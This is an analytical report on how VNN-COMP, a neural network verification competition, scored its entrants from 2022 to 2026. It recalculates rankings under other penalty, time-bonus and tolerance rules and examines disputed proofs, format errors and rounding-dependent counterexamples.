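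VERAPAK, a tool from Utah State University, has a record similar to CGDTest's on cifar-biasfield, with 71 credited proofs and one penalty. This benchmark supplied 86.3 of VERAPAK's 98.2 points. The competition version searched over discrete points for verification. Its developers had built it to produce counterexamples quickly, but it found only six on all the scored benchmarks.

### The choice of benchmarks

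CGDTest also benefited from entering 12 of the 13 benchmarks. It finished fifth, 9.4 points ahead of PeregriNN, a verifier from the University of California, Irvine, which entered seven. On those seven, all of which CGDTest also entered, PeregriNN scored 399.0 points and CGDTest 42.9 (own arithmetic). CGDTest made up the difference on the five benchmarks that PeregriNN skipped.

Two of these are closely related. The organisers' overview lists "SRI ResNet A/B" as one of twelve scored benchmarks, but they scored A and B separately. Both use the same network architecture, trained against a weaker attack in A and a stronger one in B, because the proposers wanted to compare training methods. CGDTest received 177 points for the pair. If the organisers had pooled the instances into one benchmark, CGDTest would have received 87.5 points for it and 318.9 overall, placing seventh, behind PeregriNN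 and Marabou (own arithmetic).

### What full points are worth to a falsifier

CGDTest is a poor test of the new rule for easy counterexamples because most of its points came from reported proofs. If it had reported only its 101 counterexamples and made no errors, it would have scored 180.3 points without the time bonus and come eighth. Including the 29 penalties on proven instances would lower that score to 61.9 and put it tenth. These and all the following scores are this report's own calculations from the published benchmark tables.

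Suppose a falsifier found all 232 counterexamples known from the scored benchmarks, including the one that the α,β-CROWN team supplied late, but never reported a proof. At 10 points per counterexample, it would score 324.8 without the time bonus and place eighth among twelve tools. At 1 point each, it would score 62.9 and place eleventh. Awarding full points can thus add up to 262 points to a falsifier's score, but even a perfect falsifier would place no higher than eighth because most of the solved instances were proofs. Brix and colleagues mention a separate category for falsifiers as a future option.

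The effect of dropping the 1-point class lies between these extremes, but its size cannot be determined from the published data. Applying the 2021 rule requires knowing which instances random tests or a simple attack can falsify. The 2022 results include no baseline like randgen, and short run-times do not reliably identify these instances, since a fast verifier may also find a difficult counterexample quickly. Measuring the effect would require running the old attack on the 2022 networks.

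The tables allow a check of two extremes for the real entrants: every counterexample earns 10 points, or every one earns 1. Without the time bonus, the order of all eleven tools is the same in both cases. A mixture of easy and hard counterexamples could still produce a different order, but the rule is unlikely to have decided any of the leading places. For instance, the fourth-placed nnenum leads PeregriNN by 112 points in one case and by 82 in the other.

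### Without the bonus and with a larger penalty

The other parts of the formula are easier to change after the fact. The next table rescores 2022 in three ways: without the time bonus, with a penalty of 150 points instead of 100, and with both changes, which match the values the organisers adopted in 2023. The tools' answers, the organisers' judgements and the floor at zero stay the same.

| Tool | Published | No time bonus | Penalty of 150 | Both changes |
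|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1274.9 | 1282.0 | 1268.0 | 1273.8 |
| MN-BaB | 1017.5 | 1048.1 | 1017.5 | 1048.1 |
| VeriNet | 892.4 | 964.1 | 892.4 | 964.1 |
| nnenum | 534.0 | 554.5 | 534.0 | 554.5 |
| CGDTest | 408.4 | 401.3 | 354.9 | 348.4 |
| PeregriNN | 399.0 | 442.4 | 399.0 | 442.4 |
| Marabou | 372.2 | 389.4 | 355.0 | 370.2 |
| Debona | 222.9 | 230.0 | 222.9 | 230.0 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
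| VERAPAK | 98.2 | 90.9 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| AveriNN | 29.1 | 33.8 | 29.1 | 33.8 |

Only the tools in fifth to seventh place switch positions. Either change alone puts PeregriNN ahead of CGDTest. Removing the bonus gains PeregriNN 43.4 points because it was accurate but slow. On collins-rul-cnn, for example, it solved 56 instances but received no bonus points. VeriNet gains even more, 71.7 points, but stays third.

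The larger penalty lowers CGDTest's score by 53.5 points. The drop would be larger if benchmark scores were not floored at zero. At 100 points per penalty, CGDTest's totals were already below zero on four benchmarks, which account for 28 of its 41 penalties: 15 on collins-rul-cnn, seven on oval21, four on vggnet16 and two on nn4sys. At 150 points, its totals on mnist-fc, rl-benchmarks and tllverifybench also fall below zero. On one vggnet16 instance, CGDTest found a counterexample after 642 seconds that no other verifier found, but its four penalties kept its score on that benchmark at the floor of 0%.

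With both changes, CGDTest drops to seventh, 21.8 points behind Marabou. With the larger penalty alone, the two are less than 0.1 points apart, too close for a meaningful order. Marabou's score is also questionable, because its uniform times on oval21, a benchmark of image networks, suggest an error in how it handled the benchmark. It answered 20 instances, ten in about 6 seconds or less and ten in about 4.3 seconds, although α,β-CROWN needed more than nine minutes for some of them. The organisers credited 19 of these answers as proofs and penalised the twentieth because other tools had a counterexample. Without any points from oval21, Marabou would still be sixth under both changes, with 354.8 points to CGDTest's 348.4.

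## 2023 and 2024: a larger penalty and no reward for speed

In 2023 the organisers raised the penalty from 100 to 150 points, removed the time bonus and began to use start-up times only to adjust the time limits. All three rules also applied in 2024, and Ladner and colleagues list them for 2026 in almost the same words, including the remark that the penalty had "increased compared to 2022".

Brix and colleagues give no reason for any of these changes in their account of the 2024 rules. Two problems from earlier years may have contributed. Measured start-up times were noisy, which matters much less without a speed bonus, and CGDTest had come fifth in 2022 despite 41 penalties.

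Seven teams took part in 2023 and eight in 2024, and α,β-CROWN won both times. The 2023 competition had ten scored and four unscored benchmarks. The organisers finalised the 2024 rules in May and teams submitted their tools by mid-July, so they knew the penalty for an error while they were still preparing them.

### Speed without a bonus

On the ACAS Xu benchmark, nnenum finished well ahead of α,β-CROWN in 2021, apparently through speed alone. In 2024, with no bonus for speed, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances and nnenum solved 185, so they scored 100% and 99.5%.

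nnenum was still the faster tool on many of these instances. On the first one, it took 0.6 seconds after subtraction of its start-up time, NeVer2 took 1.9 and α,β-CROWN 2.9 (own arithmetic). Under the old rules nnenum would have received 12 points, NeVer2 11 and the other five tools that solved the instance 10 each. In 2024 all seven received 10.

Speed still matters where the time limit is short. The developers of the verifier CORA proposed a benchmark with a small limit to encourage fast verification. Another benchmark, safeNLP, consists of small networks that classify sentences for chatbots, and it allows only 20 seconds per instance. NNV, which is written in MATLAB, needed 23.5 seconds to start, so without the adjustment it would have run out of time on every instance. Instead, it solved 331 of the 1,080 instances and earned 30.6 of its 530.0 points there.

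The adjustment depends on an accurate measurement of start-up time. The verifier NeuralSAT was measured at 0.3 seconds, but none of its first 46 proofs on ACAS Xu took less than 4.25 seconds, so the 0.3 seconds may come from a run that ended early. In 2022 NeuralSAT could have lost many bonus points through such an error, whereas in 2024 it would have lost at most about four seconds of working time per instance.

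### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a tool has an answer but is not certain of it. Let $p$ be the probability that the organisers will accept the answer and $P$ the penalty if they do not. Reporting "unknown" earns nothing, so answering pays on average if

$$10p - P(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{P}{P+10}.$$

With a penalty of 100 points, the tool must be right more than 90.9% of the time. A penalty of 150 points raises this threshold to 93.75%, which lowers the tolerable error rate by almost a third, from one in 11 answers to one in 16.

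For a proof, the chance of exposure also matters, since a false one costs points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Let $q$ be the probability that the proof is false and $d$ the probability that another tool then exposes it. The tool loses $P$ points with probability $qd$ and gains 10 otherwise, so claiming the proof pays if

$$10(1-qd) - P\,qd > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad qd < \frac{10}{P+10}.$$

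The right-hand side is 1/11 for a penalty of 100 and 1/16 for a penalty of 150. The next table shows the corresponding largest error rate at which claiming a proof does not lower the expected score (own arithmetic).

| Chance that a false proof is exposed | Penalty 100 | Penalty 150 | Penalty 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 62.5% | 32.3% |
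| 5% | any | any | 64.5% |

If rivals expose fewer than one false proof in 16, a penalty of 150 points does not deter guessing. The chance of exposure depends on the benchmark, and some proposers had reduced it on purpose. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, removed from the vision transformer benchmark ViT the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The team warns that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers and refers readers to a separate benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

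In 2024, no tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 instances in the ViT benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 84 of them and scored highest, with 840 points. A program that answered "unsat" on all 200 without checking them would have earned 2,000 points, because no tool had a counterexample to show that any of those answers was wrong.

The same program would have come second in the whole extended track. The tools found no counterexample on five of the nine benchmarks scored there, so the program would have received 100% on each. On a sixth benchmark, about power grids, the tools found three counterexamples among 69 instances, assuming that α,β-CROWN and the French verifier PyRAT found the same three. The program would have scored 33.9% on it, for a total of 533.9 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 821.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 383.6 (own arithmetic, including the program's effect on the other tools'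 percentages). Doubling the penalty to 300 would only have reduced the program's total to 500.0.

In the regular track, the program would have earned 173.3 points, less than seven of the eight entrants. α,β-CROWN alone found 993 counterexamples there, and ten of the twelve benchmarks had enough of them to push the program's total for that benchmark below zero.

The proposers' choice of instances can deter guessing more than the size of the penalty. In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team's cifar100 benchmark had counterexamples for only 3 of 98 instances, so a program that always printed "unsat" would have earned 500 points even at 150 points per error. For 2024, the team kept some instances with counterexamples so that the benchmark could expose unsound results. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 32 of the 200 instances, so the same program would have scored −3,120 points, or −1,520 at the old penalty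 (own arithmetic).

### The price of one error

How much more an error costs on a small benchmark than on a large one follows from the scoring formula. If the best tool solves $N$ instances without an error, it has $10N$ points. A penalised answer in place of "unknown" then lowers another tool's benchmark score by

$$100 \cdot \frac{P}{10N} = \frac{10P}{N}$$

percentage points, as long as its total stays above zero. With a penalty of 150, this is $1500/N$: 75 points for $N = 20$, but only 1.5 for $N = 1000$. The 2024 benchmarks covered almost this whole range.

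| Benchmark | Instances solved by the best tool | Cost at penalty 100 | Cost at penalty 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vggnet16 | 18 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| cGAN | 21 | 47.6 | 71.4 |
| tllverifybench | 32 | 31.3 | 46.9 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| metaroom | 98 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

nnenum received exactly two penalties in 2024. The one on LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering aircraft on a taxiway, cost it 25.0 points. The one on safeNLP cost 1.4. A further error on cGAN, a set of networks that generate images, would have cost 71.4 points and dropped nnenum from fourth place to fifth.

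Correct answers and errors both count for more on a small benchmark. An error therefore always cancels 15 correct answers on the same benchmark, and the break-even probability is the same on every benchmark. But a developer who can check only part of a tool's results before submission has good reason to start with the small benchmarks.

### The 2024 rankings

Only the regular track counted towards official places, so the vote on benchmarks could affect a tool's rank. The table combines the published results for both tracks, but its numbers of benchmarks, answers and penalties are for the regular track.

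| Rank | Tool | Regular track | Benchmarks | Proven | Falsified | Penalties | Extended track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 | 12 | 1,292 | 993 | 0 | 900.0 |
| 2 | PyRAT | 1000.8 | 12 | 870 | 890 | 0 | 398.5 |
| 3 | Marabou | 751.0 | 12 | 690 | 704 | 403 | – |
| 4 | nnenum | 572.5 | 9 | 643 | 755 | 2 | 72.2 |
| 5 | NNV | 530.0 | 9 | 428 | 308 | 0 | – |
| 6 | NeVer2 | 262.3 | 4 | 322 | 526 | 0 | – |
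| 7 | CORA | 251.7 | 8 | 501 | 327 | 101 | – |
| 8 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 8 | 489 | 0 | 281 | 46.4 |

α,β-CROWN had the best total, alone or tied, on every benchmark in both tracks. Brix and colleagues speak of eight extended benchmarks, but its 900 points require nine. The organisers scored two versions of the power grid benchmark separately, much as they had split a pair of related image benchmarks in 2022. This time it made no difference to the order.

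The organisers list wrong answers and missing counterexamples in a single column, so not all of the 787 penalties in the regular track are false claims about networks. All but three went to NeuralSAT and CORA, which had trouble with the output format, or to Marabou's run on safeNLP.

On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved every instance, with 421 proofs and 659 counterexamples. Marabou received credit for 300 proofs and 375 counterexamples, and penalties for 402 other answers. At least 118 of these penalties were for instances that α,β-CROWN had proven (own arithmetic), so Marabou had presumably reported violations there without a valid counterexample. The rest were for falsified instances, where Marabou may have claimed false proofs or correctly reported violations without supplying a usable counterexample. The published counts do not distinguish these two cases, and the organisers do not explain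 the penalties.

Because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, Marabou lost only the 62.5 points that its correct answers on safeNLP would have earned, despite these 402 penalties. The penalties did not affect its rank, since even a full score on safeNLP would have left it third with 851.0 points.

### Right answers in the wrong format

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, finished last with a score of 0 although it had 489 accepted proofs. The organisers credited it with no counterexamples. On the eight regular benchmarks where the tables list NeuralSAT, it received 281 penalties, and α,β-CROWN found 325 counterexamples.

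Brix and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT and CORA identified both proven and falsified instances correctly, but wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one the rules described. The developers did not notice because the verdicts "sat" and "unsat" looked right when they submitted their tools. The problem appeared only when the organisers ran the scoring scripts. On ACAS Xu, CORA received credit for seven counterexamples and penalties for 36 answers.

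The penalties went further than the written rule, which places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation "in the case of disagreement". NeuralSAT lost 150 points on each of the affected ACAS Xu instances, even though it had given the same verdict as α,β-CROWN.

Another formatting fault, a missing or wrong output in a counterexample file, drew no penalty because the organisers recomputed all outputs from the inputs.

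An appendix to the 2024 report gives a second set of rankings, headed "Results After Tool Updates". There, NeuralSAT rises from eighth to second place with 1113.1 points, and CORA's score increases to 439.5. The format can explain only part of NeuralSAT's rise. The next table changes only the published points for the two tools' 382 penalised answers. The second and third rows were calculated for this report.

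| Treatment of the penalised answers | NeuralSAT | Rank | CORA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −150 points each (published ranking) | 0 | 8 | 251.7 | 7 |
| 0 points each | 429.3 | 6 | 374.6 | 7 |
| 10 points each | 724.9 | 4 | 445.9 | 7 |
| Organisers' results after the tool updates | 1113.1 | 2 | 439.5 | 7 |

If every penalised answer had counted as correct, NeuralSAT would have come fourth, 26.2 points behind Marabou. No tool can earn more than 100 points per benchmark, so NeuralSAT needs points on all twelve regular benchmarks to score 1113.1. The original tables list it on eight, so at least 313.1 of its points must come from the other four, which are safeNLP, LinearizeNN, nn4sys and a benchmark on distribution shifts.

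The scoring scripts may have failed to read NeuralSAT's results on these four benchmarks, or the updated tool may have solved them in a new run. The published totals do not show which happened. The developers' own list of benchmarks includes two of the four, which suggests that at least some results were lost in the original scoring. CORA's updated score is slightly below what a simple correction would give, so a few of its answers apparently still did not count.

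In the extended track, the simple correction fully explains the new result. NeuralSAT had 11 penalties on a traffic sign benchmark where α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples. Turning those penalties into correct answers adds 24.4 points and raises NeuralSAT's score from 46.4 to the published 70.9. This leaves it fourth, 1.3 points behind nnenum.

Separating the tracks also helped NeuralSAT in the updated results. PyRAT entered every benchmark and scored 398.5 points in the extended track. If the organisers had added the two tracks together, PyRAT would have had 1399.3 points to NeuralSAT's 1184.0 and stayed second (own arithmetic). Combining them in the original results would not have changed any rank.

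The organisers proposed describing the format in more detail and running the scoring scripts when teams submit their tools, to prevent this from happening again. They also planned to give unreadable results 0 points instead of the penalty, but wanted to discuss the change with participants because they saw arguments on both sides. This rule would have put NeuralSAT sixth in 2024. It would not reward guessing, because an unreadable counterexample would still earn nothing, but the ranking would no longer distinguish a tool that reports violations without usable evidence from one that reaches no verdict. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026 do not list unreadable counterexamples as a separate case.

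### Other penalties, same order

The size of the penalty hardly affected the 2024 ranking. The next table shows the regular track results under four penalty values, using the organisers' original judgements, the published answers and the floor at zero. The columns for 0, 100 and 300 were calculated for this report.

| Tool | Penalty 0 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 150 (published) | Penalty 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
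| α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| PyRAT | 1000.8 | 1000.8 | 1000.8 | 1000.8 |
| Marabou | 821.6 | 753.7 | 751.0 | 743.0 |
| nnenum | 598.9 | 581.3 | 572.5 | 546.1 |
| NNV | 530.0 | 530.0 | 530.0 | 530.0 |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 | 262.3 | 262.3 | 262.3 |
| CORA | 374.6 | 251.7 | 251.7 | 251.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 429.3 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without any penalty, NeuralSAT rises from eighth to sixth, NeVer2 falls from sixth to eighth, and no other rank changes. Any whole-number penalty from 34 to 391 points produces the published ranking. Below 34, CORA passes NeVer2, and above 391, nnenum drops behind NNV because of its single error on LinearizeNN.

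The increase from 100 to 150 therefore did not change the ranking in the regular track. It removed NeuralSAT's last 21.4 points, all from metaroom, where seven penalties of 100 points would not quite have cancelled the points from its 91 proofs. In the extended track the size of the penalty made no difference, because only NeuralSAT was penalized, on a benchmark where it had no accepted answers to lose.

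A larger penalty may have led some developers to make their tools report "unknown" more often or to test them more carefully. Rescoring the results cannot measure this effect. Such caution may partly explain why the four tools without penalties avoided them.

The clean record of one of these four tools, NeVer2, is doubtful. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA each solved all 32 instances of the tllverifybench benchmark, with 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples. NeVer2 also received full points, but for 23 proofs and nine counterexamples. If 17 instances have valid counterexamples, at most 15 can be proven, so at least eight of NeVer2's credited proofs contradict counterexamples that the organisers accepted.

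Ladner and colleagues note that the numerical tolerance in earlier editions could in principle let two contradictory answers both count as correct. It is unclear whether this happened here, and a mistake in the scoring or the table would explain the numbers equally well. The eight proofs matter for sixth place, where NeVer2 leads CORA by only 10.6 points. If they had earned nothing, NeVer2 would have had 237.3 points and come seventh. With eight penalties, it would have scored 0% on the benchmark and 162.3 overall (own arithmetic).

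## 2025 and 2026: when a counterexample is valid on one machine only

Since 2022 the organisers had settled disagreements between tools by running the network on the submitted counterexample. This works only if the network gives the same output on every machine. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the competition's mailing list, Wu (2025) described inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

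Rounding can cause such differences. Networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the last digits of an output can vary.

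This rarely changes a network's answer, but it matters when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. Searches for counterexamples often end there because they can stop as soon as they cross the boundary.

### Two rankings for 2025

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers computed the results twice, once with zero tolerance and once with a small tolerance, under which a near miss also counted as a violation. Wu reports that only fifth and sixth place differed between the two. The table combines Wu's report with the places and machines that Kaulen and colleagues list.

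| Tool | Published place | Place under the alternative scoring | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 32 processors and a GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2 | 32 processors and a GPU |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 64 processors, no GPU |
| CORA | 4 | 4 | 32 processors and a GPU |
| NNV | 5 | 6 | 32 processors and a GPU |
| nnenum | 6 | 5 | 64 processors, no GPU |
| SobolBox | 7 | 7 | 64 processors, no GPU |

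A few borderline counterexamples are enough for such a swap. When tool A reports a violation and tool B reports a proof on the same instance, A earns 10 points and B loses 150 if the organisers accept A's counterexample, and the scores are reversed if they reject it. The decision therefore changes the difference between the two tools by 320 points. On a benchmark where the best tool has 1,000 points, this is 32 percentage points, provided neither total falls below zero (own arithmetic).

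Both ways of scoring can be unfair. With zero tolerance, a tool can lose 150 points because the organisers' machine rounds differently from its own. With a tolerance, a verifier can be penalised even though it correctly proved the original property. Ladner and colleagues point out that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so a property that holds as written may fail in its relaxed form.

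### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers replaced the fixed tolerance of earlier editions with a stricter procedure:

1. They check the submitted input against the input constraints with no tolerance. If a pixel may be at most 0.53, a value of 0.530002 is invalid.
2. They run the network on this input with fixed versions of the software: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12. ONNX is the competition's file format for networks, and ONNX Runtime is a program that runs them. The calculation uses the ordinary processor, not the GPU, of the machine type that the tool's team chose.
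3. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and earns 10 points. Any tool that reported a proof on the instance loses 150.
4. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but it doesn't count against a reported proof.
5. Any other counterexample is incorrect and costs 150 points.

In the opening digit example, a counterexample is an image for which the network scores the 1 at least as high as the 7. On its GPU, tool A computes 4.200013 for the 1 and 4.200010 for the 7, so it reports a violation. Tool B reports a proof that no counterexample exists. When the organisers run the network on tool A's image, they get 4.200010 for the 1 and 4.200012 for the 7, which is 0.000002 short of a violation.

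The next table compares this case with three others. To make the rules comparable, we assume the older type of rule also used a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on both inputs and outputs.

| Tool A's counterexample | Tolerance on everything | No tolerance | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact violation | A 10, B −150 | A 10, B −150 | A 10, B −150 |
| Output misses by 0.000002 | A 10, B −150 | A −150, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
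| Output misses by 0.001 | A −150, B 10 | A −150, B 10 | A −150, B 10 |
| Output violates exactly, but a pixel exceeds its limit by 0.000002 | A 10, B −150 | A −150, B 10 | A −150, B 10 |

When a counterexample's output only just misses, the 2026 rule leaves the disagreement undecided and awards points to both tools. But a tool loses 150 points if its input exceeds the limits by the same tiny amount. The difference is reasonable because a tool can move its input slightly inside the limits before saving it but cannot control rounding in the organisers' run.

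### What the rule leaves open

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds, while many verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. A property can hold for the ideal network and fail in ONNX Runtime, or the other way round. Using one fixed software version makes the verdict reproducible, but another version could classify the same borderline input differently. The organisers see no way to define validity for such inputs that doesn't depend on the program running the network.

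The hardware can still vary too. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine type with a GPU and three on the one without. If two tools on different machine types submitted the same borderline input, the organisers' check could in principle accept it as an exact counterexample for one tool and only within the tolerance for the other.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track, which has 50 instances, seems to contain a borderline case. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs there, while PyRAT and Vibecheck, a new verifier, each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. If that counterexample were exact, α,β-CROWN would have received a penalty, but it received none on this benchmark. The counterexample therefore probably passed only within the tolerance,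 although a scoring error would also explain the numbers.

Ladner and colleagues write in one sentence that only exact counterexamples received the regular score, but in another that those within the tolerance received full points. On the same benchmark, Vibecheck earned 490 points for its 49 solved instances, or 10 each, which supports the second reading.

α,β-CROWN won the extended track with 600.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574.0 and PyRAT with 478.0. If the counterexample had been exact, it would have refuted one of α,β-CROWN's proofs and reduced its score on the cruise control benchmark from 500 points to 340. Vibecheck would then have won the track by 576.0 to 569.4 (own arithmetic, assuming only one such instance). In the regular track, no benchmark's totals show a similar overlap.

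### The 2026 ranking

The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Rank | Tool | Overall score | Proven | Falsified | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
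| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Doug Wehbe and the VNN-COMP organiser Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN. More than half of this gap comes from one traffic sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. The 14 extra counterexamples were worth 38.9 points because the best tool solved only 36 of the benchmark's 45 instances.

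Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The tables support this. Agate received 955 penalties, 661 of them on safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, where other tools found 662 counterexamples. But the bug doesn't explain all the penalties. At least 14 (own arithmetic) were for instances that α,β-CROWN had proven, so Agate had presumably reported violations that did not exist.

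If each of the 955 answers had scored 0 points instead of a penalty, Agate would have scored 80.4 and still come last. On the 14 benchmarks where all its penalised answers could have been real violations, valid counterexamples would have earned it about 436 points in total, close to the scores of SobolBox and nnenum.

### NeuralSAT's 94 penalties

NeuralSAT came second in 2025 but fell to fourth in 2026, 88.1 points behind PyRAT. It received penalties on only two benchmarks, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a test for incorrect proofs. On safeNLP, its 963 correct answers earned 9,630 points, but the 86 penalties subtracted 12,900. The total of −3,270 points was below the floor, so its score was 0%. It also scored 0% on SoundnessBench, despite 27 correct answers.

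A smaller penalty could have changed third place, but the old value of 100 would not have been small enough. The next table shows the two scores recalculated from the published benchmark tables. Only the first row contains the organisers' own results.

| Treatment of errors | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 150 (published) | 1725.5 | 1813.6 | PyRAT |
| Penalty of 100 | 1735.0 | 1813.6 | PyRAT |
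| No penalty | 1860.4 | 1809.5 | NeuralSAT |
| Penalty of 150, but 0 points for NeuralSAT's errors on safeNLP | 1814.6 | 1813.6 | NeuralSAT |

Without a penalty, α,β-CROWN has a higher total on SoundnessBench, which lowers every other tool's percentage there, so PyRAT's score falls slightly. NeuralSAT comes third if the penalty is 23 points or less and fourth if it is 24 or more.

If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on the 86 safeNLP instances, it would have passed PyRAT by 1.1 points. If even one of the penalties there had remained, it would have stayed fourth, 0.3 points behind. Third place therefore depends on how these 86 answers are scored, and the published totals do not show exactly what was wrong with them.

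α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the safeNLP instances and falsified the other 662. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 proofs, which leaves 28 provable instances for which it received no credit. At least 58 of its 86 penalties must therefore be for instances that have counterexamples. On these, NeuralSAT either claimed a false proof or correctly reported a violation but submitted an input that failed the check.

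The stricter check on inputs may have contributed to the penalties. nnenum had one penalty on safeNLP in 2024 and 54 in 2026. Counterexamples often lie at the edge of the permitted region, where a rounding error can push them just outside. This could have affected both tools, but they had also changed since 2024, so new bugs are an equally plausible explanation. Rerunning the check with a small tolerance on the inputs would distinguish the two explanations.

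### Proofs that nobody refuted

In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proofs on all 200 instances of ViT, the vision transformer benchmark, and earned 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN received credit for proofs on 123. A program that printed "unsat" on every ViT instance in 2024 would also have earned 2,000 points.

ACT's other results make the 200 proofs doubtful. On cifar100, another image benchmark, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark about distribution shifts, with 64 provable and eight falsifiable instances, ACT proved all 64, found one counterexample and received seven penalties. It therefore answered every instance and was wrong on the seven falsifiable ones where it found no counterexample, which suggests that it reported those as proved too.

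None of this shows that ACT's answers on ViT are false. As in 2024, no tool found a counterexample on that benchmark. But ACT's answers lowered the other tools' scores, which were divided by ACT's 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN received 61.5% for its 123 proofs and Vibecheck 55.5% for 111.

Without ACT's answers on ViT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 2382.5 overall and Vibecheck 2313.4. ACT would have dropped to 550.3 points but stayed tenth, and no other team's rank would have changed (own arithmetic).

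SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "unsat" without a proof if no output it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the search can miss the true extremes. The organisers nevertheless credited 204 of them as proofs. SobolBox scored 100% on LinearizeNN, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, as did eight other tools.

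The weakness of this approach showed on cGAN, a 21-instance benchmark of image generators. SobolBox answered every instance, with ten counterexamples, nine credited proofs and two penalties on instances that other tools had falsified. The two errors reduced its cGAN score to 0%. No other tool had more than eight proofs on this benchmark, so at least one of SobolBox's credited proofs is supported only by sampling. If SobolBox had reported only its counterexamples, it would have scored 276.5 points overall instead of 450.8 and still come twelfth (own arithmetic, assuming both penalties were for false proofs).

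### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks can expose false proofs without relying on competitors. One is SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino's set of encoded formulas with 2 to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, which means that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The network's first output reaches 1 if the assignment makes the formula true, and its second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

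This construction places every genuine counterexample exactly on the boundary. The second output is continuous and is positive at every input that is not a valid assignment, so it must be exactly 0 at a valid one. With a function such as $\min(x, 1-x)$, an input of 0.00005 instead of 0 would raise the second output to 0.00005. If the first output still passed, the counterexample would earn full points under the 2026 rule but could not refute a false proof.

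In 2026 eight tools found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU, which was enough to expose any false proof on the benchmark without using the known answers. CORA received its only penalty of the year on this benchmark and lost 15 points. It had proven all 50 unsatisfiable instances and found 49 counterexamples, so its error must have been on the one remaining satisfiable formula. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier used as a baseline, received 14 penalties and scored 0%.

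SoundnessBench is a harder test because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, hid counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every instance had a counterexample. The team stated this in the benchmark's description and added that a reported proof would probably indicate a bug. A developer who knows this can hide the bug by making a tool answer "unknown" instead of "unsat". In the 2026 version, only some of the 60 instances have hidden counterexamples.

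The results suggest that 14 of the properties hold and 46 do not. Five tools each received credit for 14 proofs, and α,β-CROWN, which answered every instance, also found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty. If so, NeuralSAT's eight penalties and α,β-CROWN's one were all for instances with hidden counterexamples. The totals do not show whether the tools missed these counterexamples and claimed a proof, or submitted invalid inputs.

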